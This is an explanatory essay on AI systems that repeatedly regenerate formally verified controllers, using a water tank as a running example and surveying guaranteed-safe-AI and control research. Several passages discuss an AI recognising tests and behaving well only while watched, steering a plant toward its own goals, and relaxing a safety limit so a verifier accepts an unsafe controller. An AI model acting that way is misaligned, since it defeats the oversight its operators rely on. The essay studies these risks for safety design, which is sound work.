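# AI systems that keep regenerating verified controllers, and whether they are back in the control loop

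## Why have an AI write a controller instead of acting

Feedback control is the branch of engineering that keeps a physical system where people want it by measuring the system and correcting it. Engineers call the physical system, such as a water tank, an aircraft or a power grid, the plant, and the rule or program that turns measurements into commands the controller. A thermostat, for example, measures the temperature of a room and switches the boiler on or off, and the changed temperature feeds into the next measurement. Control theory, the mathematics of such loops, lets an engineer prove in advance how they will behave, for instance that a pressure will never pass a limit.

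In 2023 and 2024, several AI safety researchers proposed using proofs of this kind to get useful work out of AI systems that nobody fully understands. In one version of the proposal, the AI designs a controller instead of operating the plant, a separate program checks that the controller is safe, and the controller then runs without the AI. But plants and the demands on them change, so somebody has to replace the controller now and then. If the AI writes every replacement, and the replacements come often, it is no longer obvious that the AI is outside the control loop.

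### A tank, a pump and a proof

A water tank can show how such a proof works. The tank has vertical walls and a cross-section of 20 m², so each cubic metre raises the level by 5 cm. Water flows in at a rate nobody controls, and the level must stay below 5 m. The controller reads the level and sets the speed of a pump that removes at most 2 m³ per minute. At 4.5 m or higher, it runs the pump at full speed. Below 4.5 m, it runs the pump at whatever speed uses the least electricity. The tank also has a second outlet, which this controller does not use. A separate, much cruder backup controller opens both outlets at once and wastes a lot of water.

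The main controller is provably safe for any inflow up to 2 m³ per minute. Write h for the level in metres, w for the inflow in m³ per minute, and B(h) for 4.5 − h. Then:

1. The level starts at or below 4.5 m, so B(h) ≥ 0 at the start, while B(h) < 0 at every level of 5 m or more.
2. Whenever h ≥ 4.5 the pump removes 2 m³ per minute, so the level changes by (w − 2)/20 metres per minute, which is zero or negative because w ≤ 2.
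3. A level that starts at or below 4.5 m and cannot rise once it gets there never passes 4.5 m, so the water never reaches 5 m.

The world model is the mathematical description of the plant and its surroundings that the proof relies on. Here it consists of the equation in the second line, the limit on the inflow, and the assumption that the pump delivers 2 m³ per minute on command. The specification is the formal statement of what must hold, here that h < 5 at all times. The function B is the certificate, which is evidence of safety that may be hard to find but is easy to check. The verifier is the program that checks the controller against the specification, given the world model. For the tank, a patient reader could do this check instead of a program.

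Control theorists call a function like B a barrier function. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) uses a definition in which the function assigns a number to every state of the plant. The number is at least zero wherever the plant may start and below zero wherever the plant is unsafe. A further condition on how the number changes over time stops it from falling below zero once the plant has started. Proving that the tank stays safe in every possible future then reduces to checking a few inequalities about water levels.

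Finding B for the tank takes a minute, but for a plant with several interacting variables it is the hard part. It is a good task to give an AI because the verifier rejects wrong guesses, so they waste only time. In *LLM2Cert*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a language model proposes a certificate and, where the plant needs one, a controller. Automatic solvers then try to prove each condition, and anything they cannot settle goes to Lean, a proof assistant in which a small trusted core checks every step.

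One worked case is a plant with two variables and a cosine in its equations. The model proposed a controller and a barrier that keeps the plant inside a circle of radius 1, well away from the unsafe region. The solvers proved three of the four conditions but ran past the 30-second limit on the fourth, which contained the cosine and required that the plant always move inward at the circle's edge. The system passed that condition to Lean, where a language model wrote two proofs that failed and a third that passed. The system verified 81 of 105 benchmark problems (77 per cent), compared with roughly 60 per cent when the model got a single attempt with no feedback. Because the benchmark supplies each plant's equations, the result is evidence that AI can search for certificates, but little evidence about whether the equations match a real machine.

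### Guaranteed safe AI, with the AI present or absent

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues gave the general form of the idea in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They call an AI system guaranteed safe when it has a quantitative safety guarantee based on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. They require the specification to encode the risks that society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier must provide a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The world model must cover all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment that are relevant to the specification, overestimating them where feasible.

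Much of what people want from AI is hard to specify formally. For example, nobody has a formal definition of harmful advice. Controllers are easier to specify because, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out, engineers already routinely write safety specifications for them.

The definition allows the AI to act on the plant directly. An AI that proposes each movement of a robot, with a checker approving each one as it comes, can qualify, and so can a fixed controller that somebody checked once. David Dalrymple's programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, started with a more direct role for the AI. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) sets out a plan in which a "gatekeeper" keeps an autonomous AI agent within agreed limits. Having the AI write a controller and then withdraw is a narrower option under the same definition.

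An AI could control the tank by reading the level every few seconds and setting the pump itself. Alternatively, it could write a controller and its certificate. Once the verifier accepts them, an operator installs the controller on an ordinary industrial computer with no connection to the AI. The installed controller is an artifact, a fixed and inspectable product that runs without the AI that made it. An AI that sets the pump itself is an agent, a system that would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. If the pump broke, the controller would keep commanding full speed because its rule contains no other response, while an AI with the job of keeping the water down would try the second outlet.

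That flexibility is the reason to let the AI act, but *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026), a survey of control systems that use language models, found that guarantees weaken as the model gets closer to the fast feedback loop. The survey illustrates this with three systems. In LLM4PLC, a language model writes code for industrial controllers offline, and verification before deployment gives proof-level guarantees. In SayCan, a language model plans a robot's next task every few seconds, and a learned filter removes steps that the robot cannot carry out. RT-2 is a model that outputs robot movements directly, with essentially no formal guarantee.

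The reason is fairly simple. To prove anything about a loop with a language model inside it, one has to assume something about the model's errors. Du and Chan assume that large errors are improbable and treat the rest as a limited disturbance to the plant, which control theory knows how to handle. They present the outcome as a design template and say outright that it is no theorem. What the field lacks, by their account, is a bound on the errors and a stability proof built on it. A controller that has passed a verifier needs no assumption about its author. (They add that their ranking reflects what existing theory can prove, so it may not be permanent.)

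Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that people can use the work of an AI they distrust as long as it comes with a proof, because no AI, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem. In their plan, AI systems discover algorithms and write them as code that carries its own proof, and hardware runs only such code. They expect that the deployed code generally won't be a neural network, a prediction they call controversial.

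### Five benefits of checking beforehand

Offline verification means checking a controller completely before it runs. Compared with an AI that issues commands, a controller that went through it has five advantages:

1. The check covers every behaviour of the controller before any of it happens.
2. Nothing is waiting for the answer, so there is time for a complete check.
3. People can study the controller.
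4. Evidence from tests and from operation accumulates on one fixed object.
5. The AI cannot react to what the controller does.

A proof can cover cases that testing misses. The three lines about the tank hold for every pattern of inflow between 0 and 2 m³ per minute, including patterns that have never occurred, whereas testing samples only a few. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that ChatGPT's makers evaluated it for several months, but users got round its safeguards within a day of release. They also raise the worse possibility that an AI could recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. This would not work against a proof over all states, at least for the property in the specification, because the proof does not rely on observing the AI's behaviour.

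Complete checks are slow, so it matters how much time is available for them. Henzinger and colleagues describe the simplest method, which lays a grid over all the plant's states and checks the certificate at each point. If one variable needs 100 points, a plant with six variables needs 100⁶, or a trillion. They call this wasteful, since the plant will visit only a tiny fraction of those states, and propose a runtime monitor, a program that observes the plant in operation and checks the certificate only in the region the plant could reach next. The monitor has to finish each check before the next observation arrives, and each result covers only a short stretch ahead. It does save computation, but a check can fail during operation, and then a backup must already be in place to take over. A full check is done while the plant is still off, so a failure can be dealt with before operation starts,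 and there is time for methods as slow as a third attempt in Lean.

People can study the controller itself or the assumptions around it. Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026), in *From Language Models to Control Policies*, had a language model write controllers for hot steel rolling as readable Python programs, refining them against a simulator, because industrial process control requires policies that people can interpret and audit. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that people need to understand only the verifier, which can be a few hundred lines of code, and not the system or even the proof. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 thesis of the since-redirected ARIA programme, expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and surrounding assumptions as AI produces more of the proofs, so people must audit those.

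For the tank, checking the assumptions does look like the better use of an expert's time. A hydrologist who has seen the river in spring might immediately object to "inflow up to 2 m³ per minute". The specification can also be wrong from the start if a language model wrote it as well as the controller. *From Natural Language to Certified H-infinity Controllers* (2025) describes a system in which one AI agent turns plain-language requirements into formal ones before other agents do the mathematics. *NL2RCtrl* (2026) treats misreading at that step as a measurable risk. Its method either issues a controller or abstains, and it keeps the probability of issuing one that violates the intended requirement below a chosen level.

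Track records matter because proofs leave things out. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports on security software that AI coding agents wrote and formally verified. Some defects survived the proofs, among them a key derivation that had transposed parts but met every proof obligation. Weaker checks caught such defects: known test cases, trial connections with other software, and people reading the specifications. A year of running the tank might likewise show that the level sensor sticks in frost or that the pump needs a minute to reach full speed, neither of which appears in the three lines.

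Evidence of this sort applies only to the system that produced it. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without driver intervention, Dalrymple and colleagues reason, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, provided that conditions stay the same. They add that a developer presumably pays for a thorough test suite again with each new system. They offer this as an argument for proofs, whose methods carry over between systems, but it is equally a reason to keep a well-tried controller in service.

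The last benefit is that once an AI has written a controller and has no connection to the plant, it cannot use the plant's responses to choose what to do next. An AI that sets a tank's pump itself sees the level change and can use that to choose its next command, in pursuit of whatever goal it actually has. This benefit has little to do with proof. It would hold even if the controller had no certificate, and a perfect verifier that approves an AI's commands one by one does not stop the AI from learning how the plant and the people around it respond. Dalrymple and colleagues keep the AI from touching the world directly by requiring the verifier to approve every output, but that is a weaker separation than having no connection to the plant.

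### Why the controller needs replacing

Suppose heavy rain raises the inflow to the tank to 3 m³ per minute. With the pump at full capacity, the tank still gains 1 m³ per minute and the level rises 5 cm per minute, so it goes from 4.5 m to the 5 m limit in ten minutes. If the inflow is instead 2 m³ per minute but wear has cut the pump's capacity to 1.5, the same rise takes twenty minutes. The proof is still correct, but its second line assumes an inflow of at most 2 and a pump that removes 2, and each case breaks one of those assumptions. The pump alone cannot keep up with a steady inflow of 3, so a new controller would have to use the second outlet.

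A requirement can change even if the tank doesn't. If the owner lowers the limit from 5 m to 4 m, the old certificate still proves that the water stays at or below 4.5 m, but that is no longer enough. A controller that runs the pump at full capacity from 3.5 m upwards would meet the new limit if the water starts at or below 3.5 m. The same three-line proof would work with 3.5 in place of 4.5.

The proposals allow for failed assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues want a runtime monitor to look for signs that the world model is inaccurate and a trustworthy backup to take over when it finds them. Dalrymple describes the backup as giving up performance in return for stronger guarantees over a wider range of situations. For the tank, the backup is the program that opens everything. It is safe at higher inflows because it removes more water than the pump alone, but nobody wants to waste water for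 weeks. Somebody still has to produce a new main controller while the backup runs.

A guarantee also weakens over time, even if nothing visible goes wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε in each of n steps, a controller proved safe relative to it is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If each step is a day and ε is one in a thousand, this lower bound falls to about 69 per cent after a year, though the true probability may be much higher. They therefore suggest deploying a system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again, shut down or move to a safe mode. Repeated verification was thus part of the proposal early on.

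Some researchers already design for controllers that are replaced much more often. *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) deals with systems that adjust themselves as their environment changes. Before each run, these systems must deploy a controller guaranteed to meet their requirements on a model that may be entirely new. Language models write the controllers, using feedback from verification.

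An AI that redesigns the tank's controller once in ten years is like an engineering firm that wins the contract again. An AI that does so every ten minutes, after reading how the water responded to its previous design, is choosing what happens to the tank based on the effects of its earlier choices. That fits the definition of an agent given above, even if every controller came with a valid proof. The third condition of guaranteed safe AI also becomes awkward to apply. If the world model must cover all potential future effects of the AI system, and that system is the AI writing the controllers, those effects include controllers it has not written yet. Re-synthesis, which means producing a new controller to replace one in service, takes several steps between a change in the tank and a new program at the pump, and there is more than one test for whether a system is in a control loop. The question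 is whether an AI that replaces the controller each time counts as acting again, and how many of the five benefits remain if it does.

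## How a controller is regenerated after a change

Replacing the tank's controller takes five steps. A monitor detects a change, somebody corrects the mathematics, an AI writes a candidate, a verifier checks it, and an operator or a program installs it.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Measurements from the plant, and the assumptions behind the current proof | A warning that an assumption has failed |
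| Updating | The warning, recent data, and any new requirement from people | A new world model, a new specification, or both |
| Generating | The new model and specification, and the reasons why earlier candidates failed | A candidate controller, often with a certificate |
| Verifying | The candidate, the model and the specification | Acceptance or a counterexample |
| Deploying | The accepted controller | A running controller, and new assumptions for the monitor to watch |

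A counterexample is a specific situation in which the candidate violates the specification. The AI uses it to work out what to fix, so generation and verification usually repeat several times before a new controller reaches the plant.

### From a rising water level to a new program

In his thesis for ARIA, Dalrymple wanted the monitor to focus especially on the propositions that a safety proof uses. For the tank, those are the limit on the inflow and the capacity of the pump, both 2 m³ per minute.

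Suppose the tank has no inflow meter, and the level is rising by 2.5 cm per minute with the pump at full speed. The tank's cross-section is 20 m², so inflow exceeds outflow by 0.5 m³ per minute. The proof rules this out if its two assumptions hold, so at least one of them must be false.

The data are not enough to tell which one. An inflow of 2.5 with a healthy pump would cause this rise, and so would an inflow of 1.5 with a pump that has worn down to 1. Suppose the pump is worn, but whoever updates the world model attributes the rise to the river. The new model allows an inflow of up to 2.5 and still assumes the pump removes 2. The AI writes a controller that, from 4.5 m upwards, also opens the second outlet far enough to release 0.5. The verifier correctly accepts it, because 2 + 0.5 covers the largest inflow in the model. The real tank now loses 1.5 m³ per minute, which happens to match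 the inflow that day, so the level stops rising. When the inflow next reaches 2, which even the original model allowed for, the level starts rising again.

The monitor would catch this second rise, so the cycle can correct its own mistakes, but only once the water is heading for the limit. No proof covers the updating step, which is also where methods differ most. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems*, deal with factory lines that wind thin, flexible material from one roll to another. During scheduled downtime, their software re-estimates the line's physical parameters by searching for the values that best reproduce recorded measurements, with a penalty for values far from the equipment's specifications. The penalty is sensible on average, but on the tank it could favour the wrong explanation, because a pump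 at half its rated capacity departs further from the specifications than a river slightly above its limit.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes having a language model do the updating. In its example, a blocked corridor invalidates part of a warehouse delivery robot's specification. The language model revises the specification, writes a small program that describes how the warehouse now behaves, and submits it to a model checker, which works through the possible behaviours of a model and computes whether a formal requirement holds. Any errors go back to the language model for another attempt. This is a proposal for future research, with no experiment behind it. If one language model drafts both the requirement and the world model, the checker can find a conflict between them but can't determine whether either matches the warehouse.

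Some changes create no mismatch to detect. When the owner lowers the tank's limit, for example, a person has to start the cycle by entering the new specification.

Suppose the inflow can now reach 3 m³ per minute, the pump is healthy and the model reflects both facts. The AI first proposes opening the second outlet at 4.5 m to add 0.5 m³ per minute of outflow. The verifier returns a counterexample in which a steady inflow of 3 raises the level from 4.5 m by 2.5 cm per minute, so that it reaches 5 m after twenty minutes. The AI raises the extra outflow to 1, and the three-line proof from the previous section then holds with 3 in place of 2. Deployment puts the new program in control of the pump, a switch that has its own hazards. It also gives the monitor the new inflow limit, without which the monitor would raise an alarm at every inflow between 2 and 3.

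Regeneration takes time, and conditions may change meanwhile. Du and Chan point out that a language model's answer rests on data from the moment of the request, so it is already somewhat out of date when it reaches the plant. If the inflow is still rising while the AI works on a limit of 3, the new proof may be obsolete by the time it arrives.

### The same loop in self-adaptive software

Software engineers have studied cycles like this one for more than twenty years under the name "self-adaptive systems". They usually describe them with the monitor-analyse-plan-execute loop, which goes back to a 2003 paper by Kephart and Chess. *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems* (2025) defines this as a loop that monitors a system and its environment, analyses the situation and the options for adapting, plans the best option and executes the plan. The four functions share a store of knowledge, so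 the loop is usually abbreviated as MAPE-K. *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2025) separates the managed system, which interacts with the outside world, from the managing system, a feedback loop that manages it.

For the tank, the managed system is the installed controller and its pump. The managing system is the monitor, the AI, the verifier and whoever installs the result. Updating the world model is analysis, generating and verifying a controller is planning, and deploying it is execution. The shared knowledge consists of the world model, the specification and any controllers left over from earlier rounds.

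Those stored controllers give the planner more choice than the five steps suggest. After a change it has three options:

- Keep the current controller. If a new survey shows that the tank's inflow never exceeds 1.5, the old controller is still provably safe.
- Reuse a stored one. A tank that floods every spring may already have last year's flood controller on file.
- Generate a new one.

Even when the system keeps its controller, the verifier has to check it again with the new world model, because the old proof relied on the old model. This usually takes much less computation than searching for a controller, and the next experiment shows how much less.

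### Keep, reuse or generate: one experiment

In *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems*, Arya, Maghera and colleagues built a program called the adaptation manager that makes this choice before each run in a new environment. It first checks whether the current controller meets the requirements there, then tries the others in its library. It uses a language model to generate a new controller only if none passes.

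In the main test, a robot on a square grid has to visit three goals in order. Each move succeeds with probability 0.7 and slips to each side with probability 0.15. Some cells are blocked, and a moving obstacle patrols a fixed route. The robot must reach each goal with probability at least 0.8 and must keep out of later goals until their turn, also with probability at least 0.8. On each leg, it must avoid the moving obstacle with probability at least 0.7. The grids differ in size and layout, so memorising the right moves for one doesn't help a controller on the next.

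The language model therefore writes general rules in an ordered list. Each rule has a condition and the moves it permits, and the robot follows the first rule that permits any move. The conditions use terms that the researchers wrote by hand, including ones for whether a move brings the robot closer to the next goal or could slip into the obstacle's path. Conditions can contain no numbers except 0 and 1, so the model cannot hard-code the coordinates of one map.

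PRISM, a model checker for systems that involve chance, then computes the probability that each requirement holds. It uses the model's states and transition probabilities, so a pass proves the requirement only for that model. If a rule list fails, the language model gets a report on the situations where the robot is most likely to make an irreversible mistake, with the rule responsible and the risk of each possible move. One early rule list avoided the obstacle on the first leg with probability 0.187, below the required 0.7. The report showed a rule that allowed only a downward move from a certain cell, where a slip could end in a collision. The language model's next version barred risky moves from that rule on every map. The report leaves out the best move because the language model might copy it. After several attempts, an ordinary search program tries small edits to the best lists, such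 as dropping a rule or swapping two.

The researchers gave the models training grids no larger than 11×11 and tested the resulting rules on unseen grids of up to 20×20. Rule lists by Claude Haiku 5.5 passed on 91 per cent of the grids with random obstacles and 89 per cent of those that followed a layout pattern. Policies from reinforcement learning, the strongest alternative, passed on 77 and 60 per cent. GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored between 68 and 94 per cent. Feedback from PRISM and the repairs improved the results considerably. Claude's first drafts passed on only 76 per cent of the random grids and 43 per cent of the patterned ones.

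Re-verifying a stored rule list took a median of 2.7 seconds, while generating a new one took 808 seconds, about 300 times as long. At an inflow of 3 m³ per minute, the tank would have reached its limit before a new list was ready. PRISM can also compute a controller for a single map without a language model. On the grids, this took 15 to 103 times as long as re-verification, but it was still faster than asking the language model at every size timed. Generating a new rule list therefore saves time only if the list is reused. It broke even after about nine 10×10 maps or three 14×14 maps.

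Arya and colleagues ran the manager through sequences of maps with three different starting libraries to see how often it used each option. In the hand-chosen sequences, keeping or reusing a rule list was enough in about 85 per cent of runs. In randomly drawn sequences it was enough in about 95 per cent, mostly by keeping the current list. When a new controller was needed in the hand-chosen sequences, 9 of 13 attempts succeeded.

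Results were much worse on a simplified Pac-Man game. The only requirement was that the two ghosts, which move at random, catch Pac-Man with probability at most 0.56. Stored rule lists handled every game of up to 20 steps, but all 13 attempts to generate a controller for the longer games failed. PRISM's calculations show that a controller that met the requirement existed for each of those games, so the failures came from the generator.

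The reuse rates probably depend heavily on how alike the environments are. These environments came from a few benchmark families, and the sequences used maps that the researchers had also consulted while developing the method, which they acknowledge may have inflated the results. A rule list can be verified even if its robot hits the obstacle on three legs out of ten, because the requirement allows that.

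The experiment also skips the monitoring and updating steps of the cycle, because the manager receives the exact probabilities and layout of each new map, as if those steps had been done without error. Each run also waits until the manager has decided, which would not be possible with the tank. Within those limits, the experiment shows that the system can deploy a freshly checked controller before every run even though the language model writes one only occasionally. In at least 85 per cent of the runs on grids, the language model was not needed.

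### What other systems mean by "verified"

The word "verified" covers a wide range of checks. The usage closest to Arya and colleagues' is in *From Natural Language to Certified H-infinity Controllers*, where a numerical solver produces a mathematical bound on how strongly any disturbance can affect the quantities under control. The system also runs 50 simulations to check properties that the bound doesn't cover, such as overshoot. The 14 benchmark plants are small, with two to four variables, and the proof applies to a linear model of each.

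Li and colleagues' framework is one of the few that covers the whole cycle. A monitoring agent compares the line's performance with a baseline and, if the difference is unusually large, another agent diagnoses the problem and proposes new controller settings. A safety filter then verifies the settings by simulation. They must keep the motors within their limits, improve on the current controller and stay within a tolerance when the line's parameters vary.

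Li and colleagues tested all this with a second simulation in place of the real line. They deliberately gave the filter's simulator parameters that were wrong by 8 to 50 per cent. After two rounds of adaptation, the typical error in the material's tension fell from 2.36 to 1.04 newtons, compared with 1.62 for a conventional predictive controller. This is decent evidence that a language model can tune a controller despite a poor model of the line, but weak evidence for the safety filter, which can only check what happens in its own inaccurate simulator. The abstract describes a lab-scale line, but the experiments are simulations, and the paper lists hardware tests as future work.

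Language models suit fault recovery because nobody can list every fault in advance. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) applies them to chemical and other process plants. When a fault occurs, the language model proposes a new operating mode or new set-points, the target values that the existing controllers track. It leaves the fast control loops unchanged, so it does not regenerate the whole controller.

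Vyas and colleagues describe two ways to check a proposal. One compares it with a map of the plant's permitted modes and equipment, which takes almost no computation and catches an invented valve or an impossible change of mode. It would still let through a temperature target that the plant cannot reach because its cooling is already at full power. To catch such errors, the system copies the plant's current state into a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the plant, and runs the proposal forward. The simulation accounts for physics that the map leaves out, but unlike the map check it is not exhaustive, and it is not a proof. The tutorial reports no performance figures.

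Tripathi, Akbarian Bafghi and Raissi (2026), in *Test-Driven Agentic Framework for Reliable Robot Controller*, call a navigation program verified when it passes a suite of software tests. The tests check that the code avoids forbidden libraries, that its path planner works and that a simulated robot reaches its goal without a collision. On a two-dimensional map with stationary obstacles, all five language models tested eventually produced a passing program in each of five runs, though GPT-4o needed up to 15 rounds. Passing these tests is little evidence that a program would work on another map. The finished program runs without the language model, so it is an artifact in the full sense, but it has no proof.

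*AI Control Scientist* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the label "verified" even earlier. In its system, one agent writes controller code, and a tool checks the code's syntax and its consistency with basic control theory. The code then counts as verified, and another agent tunes its numerical parameters in simulation. The parameters that finally run therefore do not go through the verification step. Changing the threshold in the tank's controller from 4.5 m to 5.1 m would also count as "tuning".

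| System | What the language model produces | What "verified" means | When the model works again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arya and colleagues | Rule lists | Proof by model checking | If no stored controller passes |
| *From Natural Language to Certified H-infinity Controllers* | Formal targets and the solver's problem | Proof of a bound, plus simulation | Only at design time |
| Vyas and colleagues | Operating modes and set-points | Rule check or simulation | At each fault outside the plant's predefined logic |
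| Li and colleagues | Controller type and settings | Simulation | Throughout operation |
| Wang and colleagues | Controller code and tuning ranges | Code checks, then simulation | Only at design time |
| Tripathi and colleagues | A complete program | Test suite in simulation | Only at design time |

The two systems in the table that have proofs are tested on mathematical benchmarks, while those most relevant to running industrial equipment rely on simulation. This is probably because a proof needs a model that a solver or model checker can handle, and a digital twin of a chemical plant is usually far too complicated.

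### When no candidate passes

A verifier that rejects bad controllers is useful only if something safe happens next. By default, Arya and colleagues' manager postpones the run and records the failure. If the robot has not set off, the only consequence is a delay. The manager can also fall back on PRISM's own controller for that one environment. This fallback would have rescued the failed Pac-Man games. It is not available on the grids, because PRISM can export such a controller only for a single requirement, and the grid robot has several.

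A running plant cannot wait indefinitely for a new controller, so Vyas and colleagues give the language model a fixed number of attempts, after which a fallback designed by engineers takes over. They suggest counting repeated failures of the same kind instead of total attempts, so that the model can continue as long as its mistakes are new. For the tank, the fallback is the backup controller that opens both outlets.

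In Li and colleagues' framework, a failed adaptation triggers a maintenance alert, and the line continues with its current controller until somebody repairs it. Similarly, in Du and Chan's model of a language model in a control loop, the last settings stay in force if a call fails or times out. That is fine if the old settings are merely inefficient. But in the most important case, the monitor raised the alarm because the old controller's proof no longer applies, so keeping that controller means running without a guarantee.

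The remaining possibility is to relax the specifications. In *From Natural Language to Certified H-infinity Controllers*, if the solver finds no controller that meets the targets, a language model relaxes them and the solver tries again. The system found a stabilising controller for all 14 plants and met its specifications within six rounds each time, but those rates are hard to interpret because the specifications can change during the search. The practice is defensible there because the model relaxes performance targets, such as the response to disturbances, while the solver still enforces stability. An AI with the same freedom over the tank could raise the water limit from 5 m to 5.2 m and obtain a valid proof for a tank that overflows at 5 m. Whoever sets up the cycle has to prevent the AI from changing the water limit and let it relax only targets such as the electricity bill.

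## What it means for the AI to be in the control loop

The regeneration cycle is a loop in the everyday sense, because each new program changes the readings that lead to the next one. Few engineers would say that the AI controls the tank if it writes a new program once a year, but few would deny it if it writes one every second. No particular interval marks the change, because "in the loop" covers several properties that usually occur together, and a system that regenerates its controller can have some of them without the others.

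### An AI that sets a controller's parameters

Du and Chan model a language model as a slow supervisor above a fast controller. At certain times t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on, the language model receives data from the plant, along with some context such as a goal in plain language, and returns a set of parameters θ. The controller is a formula κ that computes the command u from the current measurement x and the parameters. The parameters stay the same until the next call, so at every moment t between t_k and t_{k+1}:

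u(t) = κ(x(t); θ(t_k))

The measurement changes all the time, while θ changes only at a call. Du and Chan have in mind a formula that runs every few milliseconds and calls that come at irregular intervals of seconds or minutes. The parameters can be target values, limits, how strongly the controller reacts, or the number of an operating mode.

For the tank, θ could be a single number, the level at which the pump reaches full speed. Suppose the pump no longer switches on abruptly but speeds up over the last 10 cm below θ:

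- Below θ − 0.1, the pump is off.
- Between θ − 0.1 and θ, it removes 2 − 20(θ − h) m³ per minute.
- At θ or higher, it removes 2 m³ per minute.

With θ = 4.5 and the water at 4.45 m, the pump removes 1 m³ per minute. The water still cannot rise past θ while the inflow is at most 2 m³ per minute, for the same reason as before. An AI could lower θ ahead of a storm and raise it in dry weather, and between those changes the controller would react to every measurement without the AI.

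The AI may choose θ badly. Du and Chan write its choice as θ* + δ, where θ* is the ideal value and δ is the error, and assume that large errors are improbable. If the command varies smoothly with θ, an error changes the command by at most L times the size of the error, where L is a constant of the controller. For the tank, L is 20, so setting θ 1 cm too high changes the pump's rate by at most 0.2 m³ per minute. The original controller has no such constant because it can jump to full speed at 4.5 m, so a 1 cm error near that threshold can change the rate by the full 2 m³ per minute.

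In Du and Chan's template, the limit on how far the plant can deviate from ideal behaviour grows with the AI's error and with the time between calls. Calling the AI more often therefore lowers this limit but works against the proposal to keep the AI away from the plant, so the choice of how often to call it has to balance the two aims.

In the equation, θ can be the full text of a program, not just a few numbers, and κ can be the computer that runs it. Each release is then a new θ, so the model covers the whole regeneration cycle, whether releases come once a year or once a second.

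### When repeated design becomes supervision

Du and Chan sort systems into three categories, ordered by how much of the guarantee survives:

- Design-time: the language model works offline, and classical methods verify its product completely before deployment.
- Supervisory: the language model sets θ while the plant runs, and a certified inner controller keeps the plant stable.
- In-loop, which they call "LLM-dominant": the language model plans or acts directly, with weak or purely empirical guarantees.

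The language model in the driving system LanguageMPC is supervisory, since its decisions adjust the parameters of a conventional controller. By contrast, Du and Chan cite a greenhouse study in which versions of GPT-4o controlled the climate directly, with live plants inside.

In the surveyed systems, a language model's role and timescale reliably predict the strength of the guarantee, probably because only offline designers have had time for complete verification. An AI that rewrites and re-verifies the tank's controller every night doesn't fit this pattern. It works while the plant is operating, as a supervisor does, but every controller it installs has passed complete verification, as one designed offline would.

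Repeated design becomes supervision when data from operation go back to the AI and its answers take effect without a person approving each one. A design-time AI works from a description of the plant that people give it and receives no data on how the plant behaves afterwards, but in the equation, the data at t_k can include measurements taken while θ(t_{k−1}) was in force. The equation also has no term for a person who might refuse θ(t_k). The same notation could describe an engineering firm that submits a revised design every year for the owner to accept or reject, but that firm isn't a supervisor in Du and Chan's sense.

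Robotics researchers were using synthesis during operation well before language models could write controllers. The survey *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) describes methods from as early as 2012 that repair a robot's plan online. A plan can need repair because of the robot's surroundings, a failure in the robot or a new task. Some methods also let the robot refine its model of the world as it operates, and what it learns depends on where its earlier plans took it. According to the survey, making such changes without losing provable guarantees is still a central open challenge.

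### A command is a controller that lasts one step

Suppose the tank's computer reads the level once a minute and the AI replaces the controller just as often. Each controller receives one reading and issues one command before it is replaced. How it would have responded to any other level makes no difference, so the AI might as well have sent the command itself. In Du and Chan's notation, an AI that sends commands is the special case κ(x; θ) = θ, in which the controller ignores the measurement and θ is the pump's speed.

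A proof that such a controller would keep the tank safe forever is important even if the controller runs for only a minute. As long as the world model holds, the proof guarantees that a safe choice will exist at the next step, namely leaving the controller in place. Model predictive control theory shows what can go wrong without that guarantee.

Model predictive control (MPC) replans at every step. Grüne (2013), in *Nominal Model Predictive Control*, describes it as a "controller design method" in which the computer measures the plant's state, calculates the best sequence of commands for the next N steps, applies only the first, and starts again. The calculation assumes a perfectly accurate model, so if the computer applied the whole sequence, performance would deteriorate as soon as the plant departed from that model, according to the lecture notes *Model predictive control (MPC)*. Replanning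 from each new measurement provides feedback. Chemical plants adopted MPC in the 1970s because their processes changed slowly enough for the computers of the time to finish each calculation.

Now suppose a planner for the tank uses only the pump, looks five minutes ahead and saves electricity where it can. A storm brings 3 m³ per minute for twelve minutes. Even with the pump at full speed, the water rises 60 cm in that time, so the level has to be below 4.4 m when the storm arrives. Five minutes before the storm, the plan ends just as the storm begins, so the planner has no reason to lower the water. If the level is 4.49 m when the storm begins, the planner can still find a plan that keeps it below 5 m for the next five minutes. About five minutes later no such plan exists, although the planner never broke a rule.

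The planner lacks what Grüne calls recursive feasibility, the guarantee that a plan satisfying the constraints exists at every step. A common remedy is to require each plan to end in a set of states from which some command always keeps the plant inside the set. The tank's plans would have to end with the water low enough for the tank to absorb the worst storm in the world model. A controller that runs only briefly meets a similar requirement automatically if its proof covers running indefinitely.

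If MPC is recursively feasible and meets some further conditions, engineers can prove before it runs that it will bring the plant to its target. So recalculating at every step doesn't by itself rule out offline guarantees. The proof works because the planner is a fixed mathematical procedure that gives the same command whenever the plant is in the same state. It also assumes that the plant model's errors are small enough to ignore. A language model lacks this regularity because, as Du and Chan note, identical prompts can produce different outputs.

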